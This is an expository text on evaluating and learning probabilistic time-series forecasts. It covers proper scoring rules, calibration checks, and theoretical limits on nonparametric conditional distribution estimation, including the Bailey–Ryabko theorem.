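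### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose a forecaster issues the long-run distribution of the running example, normal with mean 0 and variance 2.78, on every date. This forecast ignores the latest value but still has the right coverage and a flat PIT histogram. Its average CRPS is 0.940, two thirds higher than the minimum of 0.564.

| Forecast on every date | Average CRPS | Average log score | Coverage of 80% interval | Width of 80% interval |
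|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional distribution | 0.564 | 1.419 | 80% | 2.56 |
| Same mean, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.226 | 48% | 1.28 |
| Conditional median as a single number | 0.798 | infinite | 0% | 0 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.940 | 1.930 | 80% | 4.27 |

Ignoring the history raises the expected CRPS by an amount that depends on that history. After a value of 0, the long-run forecast has the right centre and its expected CRPS is 0.610, not much above the minimum. After a value of 2, its expected CRPS is 1.108.

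Waghmare and Ziegel describe a decomposition that separates the two ways of doing badly:

average score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty is the score of the long-run distribution, here 0.940. Discrimination is the improvement that the information in the forecasts would give once their probabilities were corrected, and miscalibration is the loss from leaving them uncorrected. Both are zero for the long-run forecaster. The true conditional distribution has miscalibration 0 and discrimination 0.376. The overconfident forecast has the same discrimination, because its centre contains all the relevant information in the history, but its miscalibration is 0.046.

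A good score can hide bad calibration. The overconfident forecast easily beats the long-run one on CRPS, although its intervals miss more than half of the outcomes when they should miss only a fifth. For this reason, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports calibration alongside proper scores. The log score ranks the long-run forecast ahead of the overconfident one. Both rules are strictly proper, so both rank the true distribution first, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, no amount of data removes such disagreements, so the evaluator has to choose a rule that suits the forecast's use.

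Forecasters can also go wrong on every date and still produce a flat PIT histogram. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 dates. On each, nature draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. They compared four forecasters:

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.
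- The "unfocused" forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it, which a coin toss shifts up or down by 1.
- A forecaster from an example by Hamill picks one of three distributions at random. One is centred half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one is too wide.

All four histograms looked flat. The unfocused forecaster's errors in the two directions cancel exactly, and those of Hamill's forecaster cancel almost exactly. The expected CRPS does distinguish the four forecasters, at 0.564 for the ideal forecaster, 0.614 for Hamill's, 0.632 for the unfocused and 0.798 for the climatological.

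Two stricter checks catch some of these cases. The first is that, for forecasts one step ahead, PIT values should also be independent from date to date. The long-run forecaster in the running example fails this check, because high values tend to follow high values and so do their PITs. The second check is auto-calibration. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that, among all the dates on which the forecaster issued a particular distribution, the outcomes should follow that distribution. The unfocused forecaster fails, because the shift is visible in the forecast and the outcomes do not follow it. The long-run forecaster passes, because it issues only one distribution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) finds that, among auto-calibrated forecasts, minimising the expected loss is equivalent to maximising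 sharpness. This makes precise the advice to be sharp subject to calibration, though auto-calibration is hard to check when a forecaster rarely issues the same distribution twice.

### Comparing forecasts over many series

Evaluators often need to combine scores from thousands of short series. Some divide each score by a measure of that series' scale and then average, since the CRPS is in the units of the data and series with large values would otherwise dominate. Others avoid the scaling by ranking the models on each series and averaging the ranks, or by counting how often each model wins. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, showed that ranks and win counts can pick the wrong model however many series there are.

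One simulation drew 100,000 test sets from a standard normal distribution and compared the true model with a normal whose standard deviation was too small, at 0.85. The true model had a better average CRPS by either method, 0.56 against 0.57. The simulation then scored only the forecasts of the 99 per cent quantile, using the pinball loss.

| Outcomes per test set | Mean rank, true model | Mean rank, too-narrow model | Model with lower mean score |
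|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.09 | True |
| 28 | 1.58 | 1.42 | True |
| 100 | 1.37 | 1.63 | True |

With four outcomes per set, the narrow model won on 91 per cent of the sets, even though it is the wrong one. The true 99 per cent quantile is 2.33 and the narrow model's is 1.98. All four draws fall below 1.98 about 91 per cent of the time, and the lower quantile then has the smaller penalty because it is closer to every outcome. In the remaining sets, an outcome is high enough to give the narrow model a much larger penalty. Ranking the models discards the size of that loss, while the mean score keeps it. Propriety concerns expected scores, so its guarantee extends to averages but not to medians, ranks or win rates, unless each test set is long enough for its own average to be near the expected value.

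Corani and colleagues found the same pattern in 30,490 series of daily retail sales from the M5 forecasting competition. They compared the Poisson distribution, whose variance must equal its mean, with the negative binomial, which allows more spread and so more frequent spikes in demand. For the 99.5 per cent quantile, the Poisson had the better mean rank at every test length up to 28 days, while the negative binomial had the better mean scaled score at every length and with all three scaling factors they tried. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the true distribution of these sales is unknown, but the Poisson's advantage in rank shrank as the test sets grew. It remains unclear how to judge whether a difference is large enough to matter, because standard significance tests on very large collections tend to reject equality even when the scores barely differ.

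Averaging also hides where a forecast fails. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026), in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, propose plotting the average width of a forecaster's intervals against the average distance by which outcomes miss them, at every level from wide to narrow. No forecaster with the same information can get below the curve of the true distribution. In the running example, the overconfident forecast lies exactly on that curve, because its 80 per cent interval is the true distribution's 48 per cent interval. Only the labels on its intervals are wrong, and they are easy to correct. The curve of the long-run forecast lies above the true one, and relabelling its intervals won't lower it.

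### Limits of scoring

A single outcome can refute a forecast distribution only if the distribution gave it zero density. If the latest value is 2, the true distribution gives a next value of 7 or higher a probability of about one in 30 million, but a 7 would not refute it. The better forecast also doesn't score better on every date. The overconfident normal has a lower, and so better, CRPS than the true distribution whenever the outcome is within about 0.6 of the mean, which happens on 45 per cent of dates.

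A good average score is also weak evidence that the forecast is good after any particular history. Suppose a forecaster issues the long-run distribution when the latest value is above 4 and the true conditional distribution otherwise. The latest value is above 4 on about one date in 120. On those dates the average CRPS is about 2.75, nearly five times the minimum, but the overall average rises only from 0.564 to 0.582. That is still better than the average of the forecaster who is slightly overconfident every day. An evaluator could score the rare dates separately, but a record of 1,000 values would contain only about eight of them.

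The tails of a distribution are even harder to check with the CRPS. Suppose a forecast mixes the true distribution G with another distribution H, giving H a small weight λ. At each threshold, the forecast's cumulative probability differs from G's by λ(H − G), so by the identity for the CRPS its expected score exceeds the minimum by λ² ∫ (H − G)² dx. Let G be normal with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 1, let H be normal with the same mean and standard deviation 10, and let λ be 0.001. The expected CRPS then rises by only 0.0000018, but the probability of an outcome above 9.6 rises from less than one in a quadrillion to about one in 4,700.

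Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that under any proper scoring rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can score almost as well on average as the true distribution. If a forecast blends the true distribution with a heavier-tailed distribution H, which gets weight λ, its excess expected score goes to zero as λ shrinks, but its far tail follows H for any positive λ. Allen and colleagues showed that neither using several scoring rules together nor giving extra weight to extreme outcomes solves this problem.

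They suggest checking the calibration of the tail directly. The evaluator first compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold with the average forecast probability of exceeding it. For the outcomes that do exceed it, the evaluator then computes the PIT of the excess, using the forecast distribution of how far above the threshold a value would be. Both checks are necessary, because in one of their examples a forecaster's probabilities of exceeding any threshold are right on average, but the forecaster badly underestimates how far the largest outcomes go beyond it. The checks need extreme outcomes, and a record of 500 independent values has a 61 per cent chance of containing no event as rare as one in a thousand.

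## Why one outcome per history is not enough

A proper score can rank forecast distributions, but a forecaster has to produce them first. Tong and Wang call this task "exceedingly difficult without parameterizing the distribution", and intractable when only one outcome follows each history. They write that the standard solution is to assume that a finite set of numbers describes the series, such as the mean and variance of a stationary Gaussian process.

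### The argument and its premises

Their argument has four premises:

1. The conditional distribution is a function of the history, so the forecaster needs a separate distribution for every history.
2. A history made of continuous values never occurs twice.
3. Only one outcome follows each history.
4. One draw does not reveal the distribution it came from.

If all four hold, a record contains at most one draw from each distribution the forecaster wants, which seems too little to learn any of them.

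The conditional distribution generally changes with the history, but it need not change much. In the running example, X(t) = 0.8 X(t−1) + Z(t), only the latest value matters, and histories ending in 2.00 and 2.01 give bell curves with centres 0.008 apart. If the values were independent draws, the history would not matter at all, and a histogram of the record would estimate the forecast distribution after every history.

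Two values of a continuous variable coincide with probability zero, but recorded values such as temperatures rounded to whole degrees or daily sales of a slow-moving product often repeat. Complete histories still can't repeat within one record, because the history gets one value longer at every step. They can repeat only if the forecaster limits them to a fixed number of recent values, called lags, and assumes that these contain everything relevant. The number of possible histories then grows quickly with the number of lags. A series with ten possible values has ten histories of one lag and 100,000 of five lags.

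Only one outcome follows each occurrence of a history. A forecaster who pools the outcomes of a recurring history assumes that the conditional distribution did not change between occurrences, an assumption that stationarity justifies.

One draw also says very little about a distribution, since it refutes only those that gave it zero density.

So the premises are true, or nearly true, for most numerical series. But the conclusion also needs a premise that Tong and Wang leave unstated, that outcomes following other histories carry no information about the distribution of outcomes after this one. That premise is false in the running example. Among 1,000 values of the series, about 23 will be within 0.1 of 2, and the value after each of these comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean between 1.52 and 1.68. A forecaster who does not know the rule can treat the 23 outcomes as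 draws from nearly the same distribution and estimate F(x | history) by the share of them at or below a threshold x. The standard error of that share is at most about 0.10, which is imprecise but much better than using one draw.

The forecaster who does this assumes that similar histories have similar conditional distributions. Could a clever enough method do without that assumption?

### An impossibility theorem

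Li, Neykov and Balakrishnan (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Density Estimation under Total Variation Smoothness*, proved that it could not. They consider n independent pairs, each with a conditioning variable z and an outcome y. In forecasting, z is the history. Both variables may have several components, but here each is a single number between 0 and 1. The aim is to estimate the conditional density f(y | z), and the error of an estimate g is

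∫∫ |g(y | z) − f(y | z)| p(z) dy dz,

where p is the density of z, so common histories count for more. This is the L1 error. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and can't exceed 2 if g is a density.

Suppose that f(y | z) is a smooth function of y for every z, but that nothing restricts how it changes with z. Li and colleagues showed that for every sample size n there is then a finite set of such densities such that every estimator has an expected error of at least about 1/36 for at least one of them. A strict limit on the steepness of the densities makes this constant smaller, but not zero. Because the bound does not depend on n, no estimator's worst-case error tends to zero as n grows. In other words, no estimator is uniformly consistent, a term unrelated to consistent scoring functions. This holds even if p(z) is known exactly.

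The proof constructs the difficult cases. Take two densities for the outcome,

f₁(y) = 2y and f₂(y) = 2 − 2y.

High outcomes are more likely under the density f₁ and low outcomes under f₂. The average of the two is the uniform density, which equals 1 everywhere. We divide the range of z into m cells of equal probability and toss a fair coin for each cell to decide whether f₁ or f₂ applies there.

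If m is far larger than n, two observations are unlikely to share a cell. With 1,000 observations and a billion cells, the chance that any two do is about one in 2,000. An observation that is alone in its cell is equally likely to come from f₁ or f₂, so its outcome has density 1 when averaged over the coin tosses. If no two observations share a cell, the whole data set therefore has the same distribution as one in which the outcome is uniform and unrelated to z. No analysis can then distinguish the two cases, although the true conditional density is at an L1 distance of 0.5 from the uniform density in every cell. An estimator that is accurate when the history is irrelevant must therefore be inaccurate when the outcome depends on the cell.

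Two observations in the same cell would give some information, because they would fall in the same half of the range with probability 0.625, compared with 0.5 if the outcomes were uniform. The proof depends on such pairs being rare.

For this pair of densities, a shorter calculation gives a larger bound. A new history almost certainly falls in a cell with no observations, so the data give no information about its coin toss. Any forecast density has an average distance from f₁ and f₂ of at least half the distance between them, which is 1, so the expected error is at least about 0.5. The expected CRPS is also worse than the true distribution's 0.133, because the best available forecast is the uniform distribution, which scores 0.167.

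### What the theorem leaves possible

The difficult densities in the theorem depend on the sample size. A forecaster with 1,000 observations cannot learn which density applies in each of a billion cells, but one with a trillion observations would have about a thousand per cell and could.

Dombry, Modeste and Pic (2023), in *Stone's theorem for distributional regression in Wasserstein distance*, proved that this holds generally. Charles Stone had shown in 1977 that local averages can converge to a conditional mean without any smoothness assumption, and they extended his result to whole distributions. One method the theorem covers is nearest neighbours, which finds the k past histories closest to the current one and forecasts a distribution that gives each of their outcomes probability 1/k. If k grows with n while k/n shrinks to zero, the expected area between the cumulative distribution functions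 of the forecast and the true conditional distribution tends to zero. This area is called the Wasserstein distance of order one. The theorem requires only independent pairs and an outcome with a finite mean.

The two theorems are compatible because every distribution has a sample size that is large enough for it, but no single sample size is large enough for all distributions. A forecaster who has 1,000 observations and assumes nothing about the distribution therefore can't know whether 1,000 is enough.

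An assumption about how the distribution changes with the history removes the problem. Li and colleagues require the L1 distance between the densities at z and z′ to be at most W|z − z′|^γ, for some constant W and an exponent γ of at most 1. If γ were above 1, the density could not change with z at all, because the total change permitted between z and z′ would tend to zero as the path between them was divided into smaller steps. The running example satisfies the inequality with γ = 1 and W = 0.64, since the centre of the bell curve moves by 0.8 for each unit change in the latest value.

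Their estimator divides the range of z into cells, pools the outcomes within each cell and smooths them into a density. Under the smoothness condition, its worst-case error tends to zero as fast as that of any estimator. The forecaster doesn't have to know how smooth the densities are. They can compute estimates with many cell widths on one half of the data and use the other half to select among them, and the error still shrinks at the same rate.

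With only one outcome per history, the forecaster needs some assumption that links different histories. A parametric family is a particularly strong link, and it is sufficient but not necessary. If the AR(1) family is right, the outcome after a −3 helps to estimate the coefficient 0.8 and so improves the forecast after a 2. If the forecaster assumes only smoothness, the outcome after a −3 is nearly useless for that forecast.

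Tong and Wang train neural networks to turn a stationary series into independent innovations and back, also without using a parametric family for the series. They then generate possible futures by feeding random numbers into the second network. In tests on hour-ahead electricity prices on Long Island, their method had the lowest CRPS of four methods in each of four months. So their word "intractable" applies to estimating each history's distribution separately, which their method avoids.

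### The conditional mean has the same problem

The one-outcome argument applies equally to point forecasts, because the conditional mean is also a function of the history and one draw does not reveal it. In the construction with cells, the mean outcome is 2/3 under f₁ and 1/3 under f₂, and a forecaster with no observations from the cell can do no better than to forecast 1/2. This raises the expected squared error by half, from 0.056 to 0.083. If the argument ruled out nonparametric probabilistic forecasts, it would therefore rule out nonparametric point forecasts too.

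*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves this limit for confidence intervals when each outcome is 0 or 1, so that the conditional mean is the probability of a 1. A confidence interval is distribution-free if it contains the true value with the stated probability, say 90 per cent, for every joint distribution of history and outcome. If histories never repeat, any distribution-free 90 per cent interval for the probability of a 1 must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90 per cent of the time.

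Suppose that the probability is 0.5 after every history. Barber's bound implies that a distribution-free interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, no matter how many observations there are, whereas with a million observations one would hope for an interval such as 0.49 to 0.51. With one outcome per history, a fair coin after every history produces the same data as a world in which each history has its own fixed answer, 0 or 1, assigned at random. An interval that is valid in both worlds has to allow for 0 and 1 as well as 0.5.

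Medarametla and Candès (2021), in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*, found a similar limit for the conditional median, for which a distribution-free interval must be as long as one for the outcome itself. If the outcome has no known bounds, even the unconditional mean has no useful distribution-free interval, because a huge value too rare to appear in the sample can move the mean by any amount. The median does not have this weakness, so in this respect the mean, which is the most common point forecast, is harder to estimate than some other features of the distribution.

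Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much repetition is enough. Suppose that the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and that there are M equally likely histories. The shortest possible distribution-free interval for the conditional mean then has a length of order

M^(1/4) / n^(1/2),

up to a maximum of order 1. It shrinks to zero only if M is much smaller than n². For a series with ten equally likely values and 1,000 observations, and leaving out constants, the length is about 0.1 with two lags, 0.32 with four and 1 with six.

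With four lags there are 10,000 histories, so most never appear among the 1,000 observations. An informative interval is still possible because a few histories occur at least twice. Lee and Barber start from any estimate of the conditional mean, possibly from a neural network, and use the outcomes of the repeated histories to measure how far off the estimate is on average.

These results concern guarantees, and an estimate can be accurate without one. By Stone's theorem, the nearest-neighbour estimate of the conditional mean converges for any fixed distribution with a finite mean, but a forecaster can't state how close it is after n observations without further assumptions. If the conditional mean has a known degree of smoothness, an interval for it can shrink as n grows. Lee and Barber note that an interval can't adapt to unknown smoothness. Lee and Ren (2025) explain in *Conditional predictive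 inference with L^k-coverage control* that a similar obstacle applies to prediction intervals with guaranteed coverage after every particular history.

### How much harder the distribution is

Point and distributional forecasts both need an assumption that links different histories, so a fair comparison asks how fast each target can be learned under the same kind of link. The usual measure is the minimax rate, the rate at which the best possible estimator's worst-case error shrinks as data accumulate. Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, call estimating a conditional distribution "much more challenging" than standard regression. Whether the minimax rates support this depends on the error measure.

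Under the CRPS, the rates are the same. Pic and colleagues, with Dombry among them, assumed that the conditional distribution functions at two histories differ by at most a constant times the distance between the histories raised to a power h, where h is at most 1. With d lags, they proved that the minimax rate for the excess CRPS, the amount by which the expected score exceeds its minimum, is

n^(−2h/(2h + d)).

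This is also the minimax rate for the squared error of an estimated conditional mean with the same smoothness.

The excess CRPS is the squared error in F(x | history), added up over the thresholds x. At each threshold, F(x | history) is the conditional mean of a 0-or-1 variable, so estimating the distribution function means estimating one conditional mean per threshold. The same neighbouring histories can be used for all of them, so the total error shrinks at the same rate as the error for a single threshold. To prove the lower bound, Pic and colleagues used outcomes that take only two values. The probability of one value then determines both the mean and the whole distribution, so the distribution can't be easier to learn than the mean.

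The exponent comes from balancing two errors. Take h = 1, the Lipschitz case, in which the distribution changes at no more than a fixed speed as the history moves. Suppose the forecaster pools the k nearest of n histories that are spread evenly over the unit cube:

- The neighbours lie at a distance of order (k/n)^(1/d), so their distributions differ from the right one by about that much. The squared error is of order (k/n)^(2/d).
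- The estimate from k outcomes has a variance of order 1/k.

With one lag and 1,000 observations, the two errors are equal at k = 100. Both are of order 0.01, and the neighbours are within about 0.1 of the current history.

A conditional density is harder to estimate than a conditional mean. Under the assumptions of Li and colleagues, with densities that are also Lipschitz in the outcome and with one conditioning variable, the L1 error of the best density estimator shrinks as n^(−1/4), while the absolute error of the best estimator of the mean shrinks as n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, the error with 1,000 observations is 0.18 for the density and 0.10 for the mean. Estimating the density with an error of 0.10 takes about 10,000 observations.

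A density is harder to estimate because it describes how outcomes are concentrated around each single value. To estimate its height at a value y, the forecaster can use only pairs with a history near the current one and an outcome near y. If both windows have width 0.18, about 32 of 1,000 pairs fall inside them, and the sampling error is about 1/√32 = 0.18, the same as the error from the width of the windows. An estimate of the distribution function at y can use every pair with a nearby history, whether its outcome is above or below y.

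The disadvantage shrinks if the density is a smoother function of the outcome. For one outcome variable, the general rate of Li and colleagues is n^(−1/(2 + 1/β + d/γ)), where β is the smoothness in the outcome, γ the smoothness in the history and d the number of lags. As β increases, 1/β goes to zero, and for Lipschitz problems with one lag the rate approaches n^(−1/3), the same as for the mean. Forecasting a distribution instead of a mean does not slow the rate if the forecast is scored by the CRPS, but the log score requires the density itself, which slows the rate by an amount that depends on how rough the density might be.

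*Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (Park, Moon and Kim, 2026) derives error rates for outcomes with several components, such as a path of future values. With one lag and Lipschitz dependence, the Wasserstein error for a single future value shrinks as n^(−1/3), the same rate as for the mean. For the joint distribution of five future values, with no assumption about its shape, it shrinks only as n^(−1/6). With 1,000 observations, n^(−1/3) is 0.10 and n^(−1/6) is 0.32. Forecasting the means of the five values takes only five separate regressions, each with the n^(−1/3) rate. Forecasting a distribution therefore adds the most error for questions about the whole path, such as the chance that losses over five days exceed a limit. The paper also shows that these rates hold however the histories are distributed, even if most of them cluster in a few places.

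### The effect of the number of lags

The number of lags usually matters more than the choice between a mean and a distribution. The table uses Pic and colleagues' rate for Lipschitz problems. Its numbers indicate only orders of magnitude because they leave out constants, which depend on the scale of the series and how fast its distribution changes.

| Lags | Excess CRPS, 1,000 pairs | Excess CRPS, 1 million pairs | Pairs needed for 0.01 |
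|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 thousand |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 10 thousand |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 10 million |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 1 trillion |
| Correct parametric model | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 100 |

With ten lags, a history has almost no close neighbours. If 1,000 histories are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that contains 100 of them must cover 79 per cent of the range of every lag. The best compromise between having many neighbours and having close ones uses only about three. The mean is then almost as hard to estimate as the density. The absolute error of the mean is of order 0.56, and the L1 error of the density is of order 0.59.

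The last row of the table is for a parametric family that contains the true distribution. Parameter errors are typically of order n^(−1/2), and they shift the forecast distribution function by a similar amount. The excess CRPS depends on the square of this shift, so it is of order 1/n. *Minimax Rates for Conditional Density Estimation via Empirical Entropy* (Bilodeau, Foster and Roy, 2021) proves a corresponding result for the log score, with an excess of order p/n for a family with p parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

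A linear model with ten lags has about ten coefficients, so its excess would be of order 0.01 with 1,000 observations, compared with 0.32 for the nonparametric method. Each extra lag adds a parameter or two to a parametric model but changes the exponent in the nonparametric case.

Dombry and Zaoui proved a weaker guarantee for parametric models fitted by minimising the CRPS. The bound is of order n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor, and n^(−1/2) is about 0.03 with 1,000 observations. The guarantee also covers families that do not contain the true distribution, but then it limits only the excess over the best member of the family. More data does not reduce the gap between that member and the truth.

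The problem can be easier than the number of lags suggests. In *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions*, Tang and Yang (2025) studied conditioning variables that lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The surface's dimension then replaces the number of variables in the rate. For example, if a furnace heats and cools smoothly, its last ten readings might be determined almost entirely by the current temperature and its rate of change. The relevant dimension would be close to two, and with 1,000 observations the excess CRPS would be on the order of 0.03 instead of 0.32.

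The running example does not have this property, because every value includes a fresh shock and ten consecutive values spread out in all ten dimensions. But only the latest value affects the forecast. A forecaster who doesn't know this might use ten lags when one is enough, and lose accuracy because of the nine irrelevant ones.

All of these theorems assume that the pairs of history and outcome are independent, but pairs from a time series are not. They all come from a single record, consecutive pairs share most of their lags, and the outcome in one pair is the latest lag in the next. A thousand such pairs can therefore contain less information than a thousand independent ones. How much less depends on how quickly the dependence between values fades as the time between them grows.

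## What a single long record can teach without a model

Under the ergodic theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931, the average of a quantity along one record of a stationary and ergodic process converges with probability one to its expected value, provided that the expected value is finite. This holds even when the values in the record are dependent, so one long enough record gives nearly the same averages as many independent copies of the series.

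The theorem also applies to the share of values at or below any threshold x, because that share is the average of a series that equals 1 when a value is at or below x and 0 otherwise. The share therefore converges to the probability of a value at or below x. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) cites the stronger Glivenko–Cantelli theorem, by which the largest gap between the share and the probability over all thresholds also goes to zero. So one long record is enough to estimate the whole marginal distribution, whatever its shape.

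Dependence slows this down. In the running example, the average of n consecutive values has a variance of about 25/n, compared with 2.78/n for independent draws from the same marginal distribution. A thousand consecutive values therefore give an estimate of the mean only about as precise as 111 independent draws would.

In general, the ergodic theorem gives no rate of convergence. Takahashi (2011), in *Some limits to nonparametric estimation for ergodic processes*, cites a result from a book by Paul Shields. However slowly a sequence of probabilities decreases to zero, there is an ergodic binary series for which the chance that the observed share of ones is wrong by at least 1/2 stays above that sequence once the record is long enough.

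As an example of slow convergence, suppose a binary series has a one-in-a-million chance of switching between 0 and 1 at each step. It is ergodic, and in the long run half its values are ones. But a record of 1,000 values has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing only zeros or only ones, and a forecaster who sees only zeros can't tell that ones are equally common. Forecasting the next value is still easy, because the latest one almost always repeats. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024) draw the same distinction in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, noting that one can predict the next state of a chain that hardly moves without being able to estimate its transition probabilities.

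### Counting what followed each pattern

If a series has finitely many possible values and the forecaster uses a fixed number of lags, the ergodic theorem also recovers the conditional distribution. Take a record of 10,000 days, each either wet or dry, and two lags. Suppose that the pattern "wet, wet" occurred 2,500 times and that a wet day followed in 1,750 of those cases. The estimated probability of rain after two wet days is 1,750/2,500 = 0.7. In general, the counting estimator is

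(number of times value a followed pattern b) / (number of times pattern b occurred).

If we divide the numerator and denominator by the length of the record, the ergodic theorem implies that the numerator converges to the probability of b followed by a, and the denominator to the probability of b. Their ratio therefore converges to the conditional probability of a given b. There are finitely many patterns, so the estimates for all of them converge together, and the forecast eventually becomes accurate at every future date.

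Estimating a separate share for each pattern of past values takes a long record. Ten binary lags make 1,024 patterns, so 10,000 observations give about ten cases of each if the patterns are equally common. The standard error of a share based on ten cases can be as large as 0.16. Reducing that maximum to 0.05 takes 100 cases per pattern, or about 102,000 observations, and each further lag doubles the number of observations needed.

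Patterns are rarely equally common, though. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet, 1997) uses Mark Kac's result that the average wait until a pattern recurs is one divided by its probability. Suppose that a binary series repeats its latest value with probability 0.9. Ten zeros in a row then have probability 0.19 and recur every five steps on average, while the pattern 0101010101 has a probability of about one in two billion. A forecaster with 10,000 observations will have about 1,900 cases of the first pattern and almost certainly none of the second, but will almost never need a forecast after it.

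Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, measured the price of counting in a way that takes this into account. They considered the excess expected log score after the pattern with which the record happens to end, so rare patterns count for little. For a series with k possible values in which only the last m matter, the best achievable worst case is of order

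(k^(m+1) / n) × log(n / k^(m+1)).

For ten binary lags, ignoring constant factors, this is about 0.3 with 10,000 observations and 0.01 with a million. When only the latest value matters, a forecaster can reach the best rate by adding one to every count, so that no value gets probability zero, and averaging the resulting estimates over records of different lengths. This result requires no assumption about how quickly the influence of past values fades.

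Guarantees for guessing only the most likely next value can make the task look easier than it is. Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi (2025), in *Pathwise guessing in categorical time series with unbounded alphabets*, guess the value that most often followed the current pattern, for series in which the influence of the distant past fades quickly enough. They multiply the excess chance of a wrong guess after each pattern by the probability of that pattern. Apart from constants, the largest such product shrinks at least as fast as √(log n / n), however many values the series can take. But the weighting makes this bound easy to meet when there are many patterns. If the last ten values of a binary series form 1,024 equally common patterns, no guess can have a weighted error above 0.001, which is far below the bound of 0.015 for 10,000 observations.

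### The theorem of Bailey and Ryabko

If values older than the chosen lags also matter, the counting estimator converges to a distribution that ignores them. The natural remedy is to use more lags as the record grows. In 1975 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked whether any method could estimate the distribution of the next value given the whole observed past, with an error that goes to zero as the record grows, for every stationary ergodic binary series. David Bailey showed in an unpublished 1976 thesis that none could, and Boris Ryabko proved the same result independently in 1988. Györfi and colleagues later published a full proof that simplifies Ryabko's.

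In this theorem, a predictor is any rule that turns the history into an estimate of the probability that the next value is 1. For every predictor there is a stationary ergodic binary series on which, with probability at least 1/8, the estimate is wrong by at least 1/4 at infinitely many dates.

The proof builds the series from a hidden chain with states 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. From state 0 the chain always moves to 1, and from 1 always to 2. From any state s of 2 or more, it moves to s + 1 or returns to 0, each with probability 1/2. In the long run it spends a quarter of its time in each of states 0 and 1, and a fraction 1/2^j in each state j from 2 upwards. It rarely visits high states, but it eventually reaches all of them.

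The forecaster sees only a label, 0 or 1, for the current state. States 0 and 1 have label 0, and even states from 2 upwards have label 1. The labels 0, 0, 1 appear in a row only when the chain passes through states 0, 1 and 2, so a forecaster who knows all the labels can work out how high the chain has climbed.

That leaves the odd states from 3 upwards, whose labels the proof chooses one at a time to make the predictor wrong:

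1. Suppose that the record starts in state 0, which has probability 1/4, and consider the moment when the chain first reaches state 2k. It has not yet visited any higher state, so the predictor's estimate depends only on labels that the proof has already chosen.
2. The next state is either 0, with label 0, or 2k + 1. If 2k + 1 has the label 1, the true probability that the next value is 1 is therefore 1/2. If it has the label 0, the true probability is 0.
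3. The estimate is either at least 1/4 or below 1/4. These two cases have a total probability of 1/4, so one of them has a probability of at least 1/8.
4. If the more likely case is an estimate of at least 1/4, the proof gives 2k + 1 the label 0. Otherwise it gives 2k + 1 the label 1. In the more likely case, the estimate is then wrong by at least 1/4.

Repeating this for every k gives infinitely many times at which the chance of a large error is at least 1/8. The chance of at least one large error after any given time is therefore at least 1/8, so the chance of infinitely many is also at least 1/8.

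The series depends on the predictor, so another predictor might do well on it. But Takahashi notes that the result extends to any countable collection of predictors, with a single ergodic series on which each of them has a positive chance of errors that do not converge to zero. Since there are only countably many computer programs, one such series exists for all predictors that can be programmed.

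The labels need not be chosen with a predictor in mind. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, describe an economy in which war breaks out with probability 1/2 in every period. In peacetime the economy is good or bad depending only on the number of peaceful periods since the last war, and a fair coin, tossed once for each number, determines which. The first time peace lasts k periods, even a forecaster who knows everything except the coin tosses has to give "good" and "bad" equal probabilities, although the toss has already ruled one of them out. This keeps happening, because there will always eventually be a longer peace than any before.

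The same limit applies to point forecasts, because the mean of a binary variable determines its whole distribution. An error of 1/4 in the estimated mean raises both the expected squared error of the mean forecast and the expected CRPS of the distribution forecast by 1/16.

Knowing the number of lags helps only if the number of possible values is finite. Györfi and colleagues also prove Ryabko's result for series in which the next value depends on the past only through the latest value, which can be any of infinitely many numbers. They give every state of the chain its own number, close to either 0 or 1. For any predictor, some choice of these numbers makes it err by at least 1/8 infinitely often, again with probability at least 1/8, because the chain keeps reaching values it has never reached before. They leave open whether a predictor could succeed at every date if the series is Gaussian.

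### Weaker kinds of success

The errors in the Bailey–Ryabko series never stop, but they become very rare. In a million steps the chain reaches about state 20, so it passes through about ten odd states whose labels are unknown at first. The chain resets half of the time, so the forecaster needs two visits to each of these states, on average, to see its label. The history therefore gives no evidence about the label on about twenty dates in a million. A forecaster who makes such errors can still succeed in several weaker senses, all of which are achievable for every stationary series with finitely many values.

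| Kind of success | What it requires | Possible for every such series? |
|---|---|---|
| At every future date | With probability one, the error at date n goes to zero as n grows | No |
| In probability | The chance of an error above any given size at date n goes to zero | Yes |
| On average over time | With probability one, the average error over dates 1 to n goes to zero | Yes |
| At one fixed moment | With probability one, the estimate for one date converges as the forecaster sees more of the past before it | Yes |

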